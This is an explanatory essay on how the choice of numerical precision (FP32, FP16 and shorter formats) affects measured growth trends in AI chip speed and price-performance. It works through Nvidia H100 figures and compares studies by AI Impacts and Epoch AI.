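# FP16 or FP32: how the choice of precision affects measured trends in AI hardware performance

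## What FLOP/s measures and why a precision must be stated

FLOP/s, short for floating-point operations per second, is the usual measure of speed for the chips that train and run AI models. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. These numbers can be 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits long, and most AI chips work faster on shorter ones because the circuits for them take up less space and use less energy. So a chip has several speeds. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, can do about 67 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers (FP32), about 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers (FP16) and twice that on 8-bit numbers.

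People who forecast AI progress use FLOP/s figures to estimate how fast computing power grows and how fast it becomes cheaper, so they must choose which of a chip's speeds to track. It is unclear how much this choice affects the growth rate. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that speed doubled every 1.43 years in FP16 and every 1.67 years in FP32. An earlier study by the research institute Epoch AI, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), gives a doubling time of 2.3 years for FP32 but no trend for the fast kind of FP16 that AI training relies on.

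### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand (also called the mantissa), and its value is the significand times two to the power of the exponent. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and its significand in binary is 1.101. Nearly all significands start with 1, so the computer stores only the digits after the point, which are 101 in this example.

The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the significand bits determine how closely spaced the representable numbers are (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024, *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*). With *p* stored significand bits, neighbouring values just above 1 are 2⁻ᵖ apart, and rounding a number to the nearest value causes a relative error of at most 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾. The table applies this rule to the formats that matter for AI, each of which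 also has one sign bit.

| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Rounding error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.000006% |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.4% |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00006 | 0.05% |
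| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.00006 | 12.5% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 6% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 25% |

FP16 and BF16 are both 16 bits long and, on recent Nvidia chips, equally fast in matrix calculations, but they divide their bits differently between range and precision. BF16, which Google introduced, has the full range of FP32 but a coarser significand than FP16. FP8 involves a similar trade-off, so it comes in two layouts. According to Dongarra and colleagues, the weights and intermediate results of a neural network need the more precise layout, while the gradients, which training uses to correct the weights, need the one with the wider range. FP4 has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so 6.5 is rounded to 6. Chips make FP4 usable by giving each small block of numbers a common scale factor.

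TF32 is hard to classify. Its name suggests 32 bits, and programs that use it pass in FP32 numbers and get FP32 numbers back, but the chip cuts the inputs down to 19 bits, which leaves them no more precise than FP16. Some studies count TF32 speeds as FP32 and others don't, which affects their results a good deal.

### From circuits to a peak figure

Manufacturers normally calculate the speed on a specification sheet without running a program. They multiply the number of arithmetic units on the chip by the number of operations each unit does per clock cycle and the number of cycles per second.

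Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each entry of the resulting matrix is a running total, computed by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to the total. Chips have a circuit that does both steps with one instruction, the fused multiply-add. It rounds only once, at the end, whereas Nvidia's chips before 2010 rounded twice, as Del Sozzo and colleagues recount. When makers state operations per cycle, they count this instruction as two operations because it does one multiplication and one addition. A peak figure therefore assumes that every instruction is a multiply-add, and a program made up entirely of additions could reach at most half of it.

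Nvidia's chips do arithmetic in two kinds of unit. The vector units, which the company calls CUDA cores, are general-purpose circuits that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. The matrix units, or Tensor Cores, only multiply small matrices and add up the results. Nvidia introduced them in 2017, and the first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices in each cycle, which takes 64 multiply-adds. The inputs were FP16, but the unit could keep the totals in FP32, as later generations can. "FP16 performance" on a specification sheet thus describes the precision of the inputs, and the sums may well be in FP32.

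*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a walkthrough of the hardware behind large language models, describes the vector units as handling the steps between matrix multiplications, such as setting negative values to zero or summing a row of numbers. The matrix units do the vast majority of the operations in an AI model.

Since 2020 Nvidia has also published "sparse" speeds for its matrix units. If at least two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, so the sparse figure is exactly double the ordinary, dense one. The chip does no more arithmetic than before, as the reference page *peak FLOPS* points out, and a model without this pattern of zeros gains nothing from the feature. Epoch AI used dense figures for its trends. They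 are the better basis for comparing chips, particularly because chips from before 2020 have no sparse figure.

### The H100 worked through

The H100 SXM, the fastest of the original H100 versions, has 132 processing blocks (streaming multiprocessors, or SMs), each with 128 FP32 vector units and four matrix units. That makes 16,896 vector units and 528 matrix units on the chip.

For FP32, each vector unit does one multiply-add per cycle, or two operations, at a clock speed of 1.98 billion cycles per second:

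16,896 × 2 × 1.98 billion ≈ 66.9 trillion FLOP/s.

For FP16 on the matrix units, each unit does 512 multiply-adds per cycle, at a slightly lower clock speed of 1.83 billion:

528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion FLOP/s.

Nvidia's product page for the chip lists the same FP32 figure, 67 trillion FLOP/s. For matrix FP16 it lists 1,979 trillion, twice the dense figure of 989 trillion, because all the matrix figures on the page from TF32 down assume sparsity.

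| Format and unit | Nvidia's product page (trillion FLOP/s) | Dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Multiple of vector FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, vector | 67 | 67 | 1 |
| FP16, vector | no entry | 134 | 2 |
| TF32, matrix | 989 (sparse) | 495 | 7.4 |
| FP16 or BF16, matrix | 1,979 (sparse) | 990 | 14.8 |
| FP8, matrix | 3,958 (sparse) | 1,979 | 29.6 |

The vector FP16 figure has to come from another source. Dongarra and colleagues give 134 trillion FLOP/s for the H200, which is the same processor with more memory. Nvidia's technical introduction to the H100 (2022) gives 120 trillion, but all the speeds in that document were preliminary, including 60 trillion for FP32 and 1,000 trillion for matrix FP16. Using these launch figures would overstate the ratio of matrix FP16 speed to FP32 speed as nearly 17, when the final figures put it just under 15.

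On the H100's vector units, going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers doubles the speed. On its matrix units, going from TF32 to FP16 also doubles it. But the chip's FP16 matrix speed of 990 TFLOP/s is about 15 times its FP32 vector speed of 67 TFLOP/s, and the remaining factor of 7.4 comes from moving the work from the vector units to the matrix units. Epoch AI similarly noted that its own ratios, which are close to these, reflect how far Nvidia optimised the chip for these formats as well as the shorter numbers. Two analysts comparing FP16 with FP32 on this chip could therefore get ratios of 2 and 15 without either making an arithmetical mistake.

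The ratios also differ from chip to chip. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, vector FP16 ran at four times the speed of FP32, by Nvidia's figures. From the H200 to its successor, the B200, vector FP16 fell from 134 to 80 trillion FLOP/s, while matrix FP16 rose from 989 to 2,250 trillion, according to Dongarra and colleagues. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, contributors worked out that the matrix operations per cycle in each SM doubled with each generation, from 1,024 on the V100 to 2,048 on the A100 and 4,096 on the H100. One of them applied the A100's rate to the RTX A6000, a workstation card of the same generation, and got exactly twice the official speed, because Nvidia had given that card half the rate. A chip's speed in one format is therefore not a reliable guide to its speed in another, so analysts have to look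 up each figure.

### Peak and achieved speed

A chip's peak FLOP/s also depends on the clock speed used to calculate it, because chips change their clock speed with temperature and power. The A100 can run at up to 1,410 MHz. *peak FLOPS* reports that when Nvidia calculated the chip's peak for a standard supercomputer benchmark, it used 1,305 MHz, which the chip could sustain at its power limit. The supercomputer maker HPE/Cray used the base clock of 1,095 MHz, which put measured results closer to the calculated peak. The highest of these clock speeds gives a peak 29% above the lowest.

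A chip's performance in use is lower still. Epoch AI cites 20% to 70% of peak for training AI models and 5% to 20% for common supercomputing tasks. Memory explains much of the gap. The H100 SXM can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it has to do about 295 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy in FP16, compared with 20 to keep its vector units busy in FP32. Power also matters. In tests for Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's H100*, a lower-power version of the chip sometimes slowed to 1,395 million cycles per second, just under 80% of its maximum. At that speed, the card could do at most 651 trillion matrix FP16 operations per second, compared with the official 756 trillion.

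Trend studies mostly use peak figures because makers publish them for nearly every chip, while achieved speeds depend on the program. Peak figures give about the right growth rate if chips achieve roughly the same share of their peak speed from year to year. If that share falls as chips get faster, peak figures overstate the growth in achieved speed, and they overstate it most in the format where the share falls most.

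### Why a forecaster has to choose

A trend needs many years of data, and only FP32 has them. Epoch AI had FP32 speeds for 45 chips that developers had used for AI between 2010 and 2023, and it compared these with 1,948 graphics processing units (GPUs) going back to 2006. Growth in FP32 speed was regular across nearly two decades. Epoch AI's FP16 data began in 2014, and it had FP16 speeds on matrix units for only eight chips. Collecting more data would not lengthen the FP16 series much, because the hardware is too recent. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's chips had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic until 2016 and could only imitate it in software before then. The chips had no matrix units until 2017.

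AI developers have largely stopped training their models in FP32. On the H100, the FP32 figure describes circuits that do a small part of the work. Epoch AI warned that this biases price comparisons in FP32 against specialised AI chips. Its current dataset covers more than 180 chips and has a separate column for each number format, though many columns have gaps. Epoch AI also observes that developers keep moving to shorter formats as new hardware supports them, so a forecaster who settles on FP16 today may face the same problem again with FP8 or FP4.

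Combining FP32 speeds for old chips with FP16 speeds for new ones makes the change of format look like growth. On the H100, switching from FP32 to FP16 raises the speed from 67 to 990 trillion FLOP/s. That is 3.9 doublings on the same chip, or about nine years of progress at the FP32 rate of one doubling every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object on these grounds to "Huang's law", a claim about the rapid progress of AI chips named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The claim is based on speeds that go from FP16 down to FP4, and the resulting estimate of progress is nearly double their own.

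Splicing FP32 and FP16 figures into one trend makes sense in a history of what developers could do with their chips, which should include the faster training they got by moving to FP16. The spliced trend is a much weaker basis for extrapolation, because there are only two halvings between 16 bits and 4, and hardly any room below that.

### Growth rates, level and slope

Many forecasts are about cost, and these usually use price-performance, which is a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its price. Epoch AI used a variant, the total operations a chip could do in two years per dollar of its inflation-adjusted price. Counting operations over two years multiplies every chip's result by the same number, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

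Studies report growth as a doubling time, a yearly growth factor, or the time to grow tenfold, and each can be converted to the others. If a quantity doubles every *T* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/*T*) per year and takes about 3.32 × *T* years to grow tenfold, because 2^3.32 is about ten.

| Doubling time (years) | Annual growth | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 62% | 4.8 |
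| 1.67 | 51% | 5.5 |
| 2.0 | 41% | 6.6 |
| 2.3 | 35% | 7.6 |
| 3.0 | 26% | 10.0 |

The estimates have margins of error, which are wide for price-performance. For AI chips in FP32, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.1 years with a 90% range of 1.6 to 2.9 years, or between 27% and 54% growth a year. The FP16 and FP32 rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues, in the first two rows of the table, differ by less than the width of that range.

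Two precisions can differ in level, which is how many times faster a chip is at 16 bits than at 32 on a given date, or in slope, which is how fast each speed grows. If the slopes differ, the advantage of 16 bits widens or narrows over time, at a rate equal to the difference in doublings per year. With doubling times of 1.43 years for FP16 and 1.67 years for FP32, FP16 gains 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 doublings a year on FP32, so its advantage takes about ten years to double.

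A chip has the same price whichever format its owner uses, so price cancels out when a chip's FP16 price-performance is divided by its FP32 price-performance. If a study finds that FP16 price-performance grows faster than FP32 price-performance, either FP16 speed rose relative to FP32 speed or the study fitted the two trends to different sets of chips. The second explanation is quite likely when half the chips have no FP16 figure.

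The level of performance alone is of little help to a forecaster, as an invented example shows. Three makers each release a chip in years 0, 2 and 4. Their chips have identical FP32 speeds, and by year 4 their FP16 speeds are identical too.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, all three makers | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| FP16, maker A | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| FP16, maker B | 20 | 80 | 320 |
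| FP16, maker C | 20 | 160 | 320 |

In year 4, every maker's chip is eight times as fast in FP16 as in FP32. Maker A's chips have always had this ratio, and their speeds in both formats double every two years. Maker B's ratio grew from two to four to eight, and its FP16 speed doubles every year. If these trends continue for another four years, A's FP16 speed would reach 1,280 and B's would reach 5,120.

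Maker C's advantage jumped from two to eight and then stayed there. A straight line through C's three points on a logarithmic scale has a doubling time of one year, the same as B's, although C's FP16 speed grew no faster than its FP32 speed after year 2. The arrival of matrix units in 2017 could have caused a similar jump in the real data, and a study whose FP16 series spans 2017 may report that jump as steady growth.

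## What circuit design predicts about the gap between 16-bit and 32-bit speed

A multiplier for 16-bit numbers needs about a fifth of the circuitry of one for 32-bit numbers, but halving the length of the numbers usually makes a chip only about twice as fast. Speed ratios as large as the H100's 15 arise mostly because designers give more of the chip to 16-bit matrix arithmetic. FP16's advantage should therefore stay constant until designers change how they divide the chip, and then jump.

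### What an operation costs at each bit width

A circuit multiplies two significands by multiplying each bit of one by each bit of the other and adding the results, so its area grows roughly with the square of the significand's width. FP32 has 24-bit significands, counting the leading 1 that the computer doesn't store, so one multiplication takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. FP16 takes 11 × 11 = 121, BF16 takes 64, and the more precise FP8 layout takes 16. Norm Jouppi, who works on Google's TPU chips, recalls that Google saved multiplier hardware by using BF16 inputs and keeping the totals in FP32, with the same results as its existing software.

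The energy needed to store or move a number falls only in proportion to its length. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), estimated in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* that moving one bit one millimetre across a chip takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Adding takes about one femtojoule per bit, so an addition uses as much energy as moving its inputs a hundredth of a millimetre.

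In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published the best-known figures for the energy used by whole operations, based on a 45-nanometre manufacturing process that was already several years old. The first two rows of the table give his figures in picojoules (thousands of femtojoules), and the other two rows are calculated from those.

| Operation | FP32 | FP16 | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|
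| Multiplication | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Addition | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Multiply-add, total in the same format | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| Multiply-add, total in 32 bits | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Going from FP32 to FP16 cuts the energy of a multiply-add by a factor of 3.1 if the running total is also in FP16, but only by 2.3 if the total stays in FP32. AI chips mostly keep it in FP32. The cost model in *INT v.s. FP* (2025), a comparison of short number formats, does the same to stop rounding errors from building up. The precision of the total matters even more at 8 bits. According to the gate counts in *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), an FP8 multiply-add unit needs 53% more gates than one for 8-bit integers, and 183% more if the FP8 unit keeps its total in FP32.

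Newer measurements also show gains closer to proportional than to quadratic. Dally presented a 5-nanometre test chip that ran 1.8 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers and 3.6 trillion on 4-bit ones. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit integers raised its best energy efficiency from 39 to 91 trillion operations per joule, a factor of 2.3, whereas a purely quadratic rule would have given a factor of four.

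One reason is that chips often use the same circuits for several formats. *MFSA* (2026), a design for a matrix unit, has a 24 × 24 multiplier that computes either one FP32 product or two, four or eight narrower products. Two FP16 products need only 242 of the 576 one-bit products, so more than half of the multiplier sits idle. But two FP16 numbers fill the same 32 bits of wiring and storage as one FP32 number, so a third product would need wider connections. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, similarly handled FP16 numbers in pairs. According to Nvidia, one instruction did a multiply-add on a pair, and the chip could issue it as often as the FP32 instruction.

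### How the ratio affects the growth rate

Let *r* be a chip's FP16 speed divided by its FP32 speed. Then FP16 speed = *r* × FP32 speed, and taking logarithms to base 2 turns the product into a sum:

log₂(FP16 speed) = log₂(FP32 speed) + log₂(*r*).

The yearly change in each logarithm is a growth rate in doublings per year, so FP16's growth rate equals FP32's plus that of *r*. If *r* is constant, whether at 2 or 200, its growth rate is zero and the two speeds grow at the same rate. The growth rates also add exactly when they come from least-squares trend lines, provided that all the lines are fitted to the same chips.

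Suppose that *r* rises at a steady rate from 1 to 15 over seven years, which is 3.9 doublings or 0.56 a year, and then stays at 15. In Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips, *r* rose by about this much between 2015, when they had no 16-bit circuits, and the H100 in 2022. Suppose also that FP32 speed doubles every 2.3 years throughout, or 0.43 doublings a year, and that one chip comes out each year. The table shows the trends an analyst would find by fitting lines to different periods of this history.

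| Years in the data | Fitted growth of *r* (doublings per year) | FP16 doubling time (years) | FP32 doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.43 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 0 to 14 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 0 to 21 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 7 to 14 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

FP16 speed doubled every year until year 7 and every 2.3 years afterwards. An analyst who fitted a single growth rate to data from years 0 to 14 would report a doubling time of 1.4 years. Extrapolating that rate for seven years beyond the last chip gives a 32-fold gain, but the real gain would be about eightfold. More data corrects the error only slowly. Even after 14 years with a constant *r*, a fit to the full series still shows FP16 growing noticeably faster than FP32.

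### Why matrix units raised the ratio

Besides doing the arithmetic, a chip uses energy to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. Dally estimates that this overhead is about 20 times the energy of the arithmetic in an FP16 multiply-add on a vector unit. Shortening the numbers can't save much energy when arithmetic is such a small share of the total. A matrix instruction does far more arithmetic at once, and its overhead is only 22% of the arithmetic energy. Vector instructions therefore use about 17 times as much energy as matrix instructions for the same amount of FP16 arithmetic.

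Epoch AI lists further savings that have little to do with bit width, including data compression in hardware and the removal of surplus buffers from the A100's matrix hardware. These savings let designers fit more operations into the same area. Designers could have used that area for FP32 instead, but their customers were AI developers, who wanted 16-bit matrix multiplication.

Speeds in Epoch AI's hardware dataset give a ratio of matrix FP16 to vector FP32 of about 8 on the V100 (2017), 16 on the A100 (2020), 15 on the H100 (2022) and 31 on the Blackwell Ultra, or B300 (2025). The last rise happened because Nvidia made each matrix unit more powerful and left FP32 speed roughly where it was. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood counts 128 vector units and four matrix units in each of the B300's processing blocks, the same as in the H100's. The real *r* therefore barely moved from 2020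 to 2022, then roughly doubled by 2025. The resources needed for a 16-bit multiplication didn't change enough to account for either period.

### Sixteen-bit speed on vector units

Vector units are a cleaner test of the effect of bit width, because both formats run on general-purpose circuits. If FP16 speed inherently grew faster than FP32 speed, the ratio of FP16 to FP32 speed should rise over time on these units too. The table compares Nvidia chips, using speeds from Epoch AI's dataset and Nvidia's specifications.

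| Chip | Year | Vector FP32 (trillion FLOP/s) | Vector FP16 (trillion FLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 11 | 21 | 2 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 31 | 2 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 78 | 4 |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 134 | 2 |
| L40 | 2022 | 91 | 91 | 1 |

Vector FP16 speed fell to 80 trillion FLOP/s on the B200 (2024). Epoch AI lists FP32 speeds of 62 and 90 trillion for two versions of the chip, so the ratio of FP16 to FP32 speed is back near 1. A trend fitted to data-centre chips from 2016 to 2020 would show this ratio rising, while one starting in 2020 would show it falling.

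The ratio of FP16 to FP32 speed halved after the A100 because Nvidia improved FP32. According to a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How cuda core compute fp16 data in different nvidia arch?*, each processing block could do 256 FP16 additions per clock cycle in both the A100's generation and the H100's, while the FP32 figure rose from 64 to 128.

One branch of Nvidia's 2016 generation of chips did FP16 arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of its FP32 speed. In another thread, *Half-precision throughput on compute 6.1*, a user asked whether Nvidia's manual was wrong to list two FP16 results per cycle for these chips, since 256 seemed right. The answer was that Nvidia had included FP16 on them only so that programs written for it would run.

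These ratios are easy to get wrong because Epoch AI's ordinary FP16 column contains matrix speeds for some chips, including the T4 and the B200. For example, dividing the B200's entry by its FP32 speed gives a misleading ratio of about 35.

### FP64, where designers gave up speed

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers (FP64), and Nvidia's main data-centre chips from the P100 to the H100 ran vector FP64 at half the speed of FP32. Nvidia then began to reduce FP64 performance because AI has little use for it. Matrix FP64 fell from 67 trillion FLOP/s on the H200 to 40 trillion on the B200, according to Dongarra and colleagues. On the B300, FP64 runs at only 1.39 trillion FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. That is about one fifty-eighth of the chip's FP32 speed.

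Extrapolating the steady past trend would not have predicted this decline. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP64 speed grew 41% a year among each year's fastest Nvidia chips, excluding the B300 because it has so few FP64 units. Three years of that growth would have raised FP64 speed from the H100's 67 trillion FLOP/s to about 190 trillion in 2025, more than 130 times the B300's speed. The decline may not be permanent, as Nvidia's specifications for the next generation, Rubin, list 33 trillion.

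Such decisions can also make shorter formats slower. The speed for 8-bit integers fell from 4.5 quadrillion operations per second on the B200 to 0.319 quadrillion on the B300, which is slower than the B300's speed for 16-bit floating-point numbers. FP4 speed increased instead. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed of Nvidia's matrix units, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

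### Emulating long formats with short ones

Software can also produce high-precision results on low-precision circuits. It splits each long number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the matrix units, then scales the products by place value and adds them, just as a person can multiply 47 by 36 using only single-digit products. Seven 8-bit pieces can represent an FP64 number, so multiplying two FP64 numbers takes 49 products, one for each pair of pieces. Even so, the B200 is fast enough at 8-bit integer arithmetic that it could perform about 92 trillion FP64 operations per second this way, compared with 40 trillion on its FP64 circuits.

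In preliminary tests by Dongarra and colleagues on the standard supercomputer benchmark, the B200 reached 68.4 trillion FLOP/s with FP64 emulation and 34.5 trillion without it. Emulation also did 70% more work per unit of energy. For Rubin, Nvidia advertises 200 trillion FLOP/s of emulated FP64, about six times the speed of the chip's own FP64 circuits. There is dispute over whether the results are good enough for every simulation. TechBriefly (2026) quotes Malaya of the rival chipmaker AMD, who warns that small errors can spread through a simulation and make it fail, while Nvidia's Ernst maintains that the method is FP64.

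The same arithmetic works for FP32. Its 24-bit significand splits into exactly three BF16 significands of eight bits each, so an FP32 product takes at most nine BF16 products. On the H100, that would allow up to 110 trillion FP32 operations per second, not counting the time needed to split and recombine the numbers. The chip's vector units reach 67 trillion.

If specification sheets began listing emulated speeds as FP32, the FP32 series would jump once and then grow at the same rate as 16-bit matrix speed. The 16-bit speed would stay about nine times higher, because each emulated FP32 multiplication takes about nine 16-bit multiplications. Forecasters would need to know which chips' figures include emulation, since a series that mixed emulated and native speeds would show a burst of FP32 growth that came from software.

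### How far the bits can shrink

Designers can halve the length of a 16-bit number only four times before they reach a single bit. If each halving doubled the speed, all four would give a 16-fold gain. FP32 speed, at its past rate of growth, increases that much in about nine years.

The savings from lower precision also shrink as number formats get narrower. An FP4 multiplication needs only four one-bit products, so simplifying the multiplier further would save little. The chip still has to align the products by their exponents and add them to a 32-bit total. In Horowitz's figures, an FP16 multiplication plus an FP32 addition takes 2.0 picojoules, and would still take 0.9 if the multiplication used no energy. Matrix units reduce the energy per product by summing several products before they update the total, but they can't avoid the additions.

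Models also need extra measures to stay accurate in very short formats. In tests by the designers of Dally's test chip, the language model BERT-Base lost 80 percentage points of accuracy on a reading test when it used plain 4-bit integers. With a separate scale factor for every 64 numbers, it lost only 0.7 points, the same as with 8-bit integers. A small image model still lost 3.6 points at 4 bits with the scale factors, compared with 0.7 at 8 bits. The scale factors require storage and extra circuits, and they account for a larger share of both as the numbers get shorter.

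Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates a larger gain from short formats because it assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. It estimates a physical limit of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits and 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, a gap of about 17 times. If each halving of the number of bits gave the 2.3-fold gain of Dally's test chip, the gap would be only about five times.

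In 2023, Dally advised getting more out of low-bit numbers through better scaling, clipping of extreme values and logarithmic formats, with examples that went no lower than 4 bits. Dally expected several more orders of magnitude of energy savings in AI hardware from all sources combined, but said "it's getting harder". Del Sozzo and colleagues call it "implausible" that the reductions in bit width behind Huang's law could continue.

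## Price lists: studies that fitted FP16 and FP32 separately

Two groups of forecasters compared price trends for FP16 and FP32 speed and reached different conclusions. In AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), Asya Bergal found that FP16 speed was getting cheaper much faster than FP32 speed. In a 2022 study for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found no significant difference and used FP32 for the rest of their analysis. The results conflict less than they seem to, because about half the rate of decline in AI Impacts' fastest FP16 trend came from a single jump when matrix units arrived, and Epoch AI had too few FP16 prices to rule out a moderate difference.

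### The cheapest chips from 2007 to 2020

In a study for AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, Bergal measured the price of one FLOP/s. This is the inverse of price-performance, so when the price falls tenfold, price-performance rises tenfold. Bergal used two kinds of price and adjusted both for inflation.

A release price is the price the maker recommends when a chip goes on sale. Bergal tracked the lowest release price per FLOP/s that any graphics card had reached so far, which was three cents per billion FP32 FLOP/s in 2017. Prices for many popular cards were missing, so AI Impacts offered $20 in a Facebook group to anyone who knew of a card that beat the record, but nobody claimed the money.

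Market prices are what sellers charge over time, often for older cards. Bergal took them from Passmark, a website that ranks graphics cards by test scores and seems to collect prices from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. The site had 38,138 prices for 352 cards from 2011 to early 2020. Some cards were extremely cheap for a short time, apparently because a seller had only one or a few of them, which doesn't help buyers who need thousands. To exclude such offers, Bergal removed the cheapest 5% of prices in every ten-day period, then took the lowest remaining price in each period and fitted an exponential trend to these prices. For FP16, which had fewer prices, Bergal used 30-day periods. A 2017 AI Impacts study had used a similar cut-off and found that the price of FP32 speed fell by a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years.

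| Speed measured | Release prices: years per tenfold fall | Market prices: years per tenfold fall | 95% range for market prices | Start of release prices | Start of market prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 17 | 16.3–18.1 | Nov 2007 | Mar 2011 |
| FP16 | 8 | 10 | 8.8–11 | Sep 2014 | Jan 2015 |
| FP16, with matrix units | 4 | 4.5 | 4–5.2 | Sep 2014 | Jan 2015 |

All the series end in January 2020. AI Impacts calls the last row "fused multiply-add", a confusing name because peak speeds for vector units also assume multiply-adds. The row combines ordinary FP16 speeds with Tensor Core speeds for the cards that have them. Bergal considered market prices closer to what people paid, and the study's headline figures are the market results rounded to 17, 10 and 5 years.

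The 95% ranges are probably too narrow. Bergal calculated them with a bootstrap, which refits the trend many times to random samples of the data. This method can understate the uncertainty when neighbouring data points aren't independent, as can happen here because the same card could remain the cheapest for months. Changing the price source also shifts the result by more than the ranges cover. From 2011 to 2019, release prices for FP32 fell at a rate of tenfold per 13.5 years, well outside the 95% range of 16.3 to 18.1 years. Another set of market prices, from the data-sharing site Kaggle, gave about 12 years, though it contained obvious errors, such as cards on sale two years before their launch.

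Cryptocurrency miners bought many graphics cards in 2017 and pushed up prices. Ending the data in 2016 changed the FP32 result only from 17 years to 16. The FP16 result went from 10 years to 8, but only two years of data remained. AI Impacts also describes this shortened FP16 trend as a fall of 14% a year, which would take 15 years, not 8, to reach a factor of ten, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

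### Catching up

AI Impacts warned that the faster fall for FP16 might be a "catching up" effect, with makers giving more of each chip to FP16 circuits, rather than more fundamental progress. Three people, including an Nvidia employee, had told the group that designers must divide a chip's limited space between different kinds of calculation. In 2017, when FP64 price-performance had not improved in five years and had even become markedly worse, the group had similarly guessed that makers were sacrificing FP64 for FP32.

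The numbers in the 2020 study fit this explanation well. The market price of FP16 speed fell by 0.10 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year without Tensor Cores and by 0.22 with them, a difference of 0.12. AI Impacts estimated that some cards with Tensor Cores were about half an order of magnitude cheaper per FLOP/s than existing cards. Nvidia began selling its RTX consumer cards, which have Tensor Cores, in September 2018. A single price drop of that size on that date would steepen a straight line fitted to data from 2015 to 2020 by about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. That is nearly the whole difference, even if the price of FP16 speed fell at its old rate before and after the drop.

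Even without Tensor Cores, the price of FP16 performance fell about 0.04 orders of magnitude a year faster than the price of FP32 performance. Over five years, that difference adds up to a factor of 1.6. Makers could achieve a gain of that size by redesigning their vector units once to process FP16 numbers in pairs, as Nvidia did on the P100.

If the headline trends continued from 2020 to 2030, price-performance would rise about fourfold in FP32, tenfold in FP16 without matrix units and a hundredfold in FP16 with them. The hundredfold forecast assumes another innovation as large as the Tensor Core roughly every five years.

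### Epoch AI's larger dataset

Epoch AI wanted more data because earlier estimates varied so widely. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two collections of data on graphics chips and removed the duplicates. One collection, from the research organisation Median Group, covered 223 Nvidia and AMD chips. The other covered 413 chips and came from the data behind *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* by Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019). They also dropped chips from before 2006, partly because they couldn't verify the speeds, which left 470 chips from 2006 to 2021.

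In 2018, the Median Group estimated from its own data that FP32 price-performance doubled every 1.5 years. Epoch AI found problems in that work, which the Median Group has since corrected. Using the merged data, Epoch AI estimated a much longer doubling time for FP32.

AI Impacts fitted its trends to the cheapest chips, while Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance for all chips and for some smaller groups. The brackets in the table show 95% ranges.

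| Chips | Number | Doubling time of price-performance (years) | Doubling time of speed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 [2.24–2.72] | 2.31 [2.14–2.51] |
| Those with FP16 figures, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 [1.69–3.62] | 2.91 [1.94–5.83] |
| Best value each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 [2.54–3.52] | 2.69 [2.40–3.30] |
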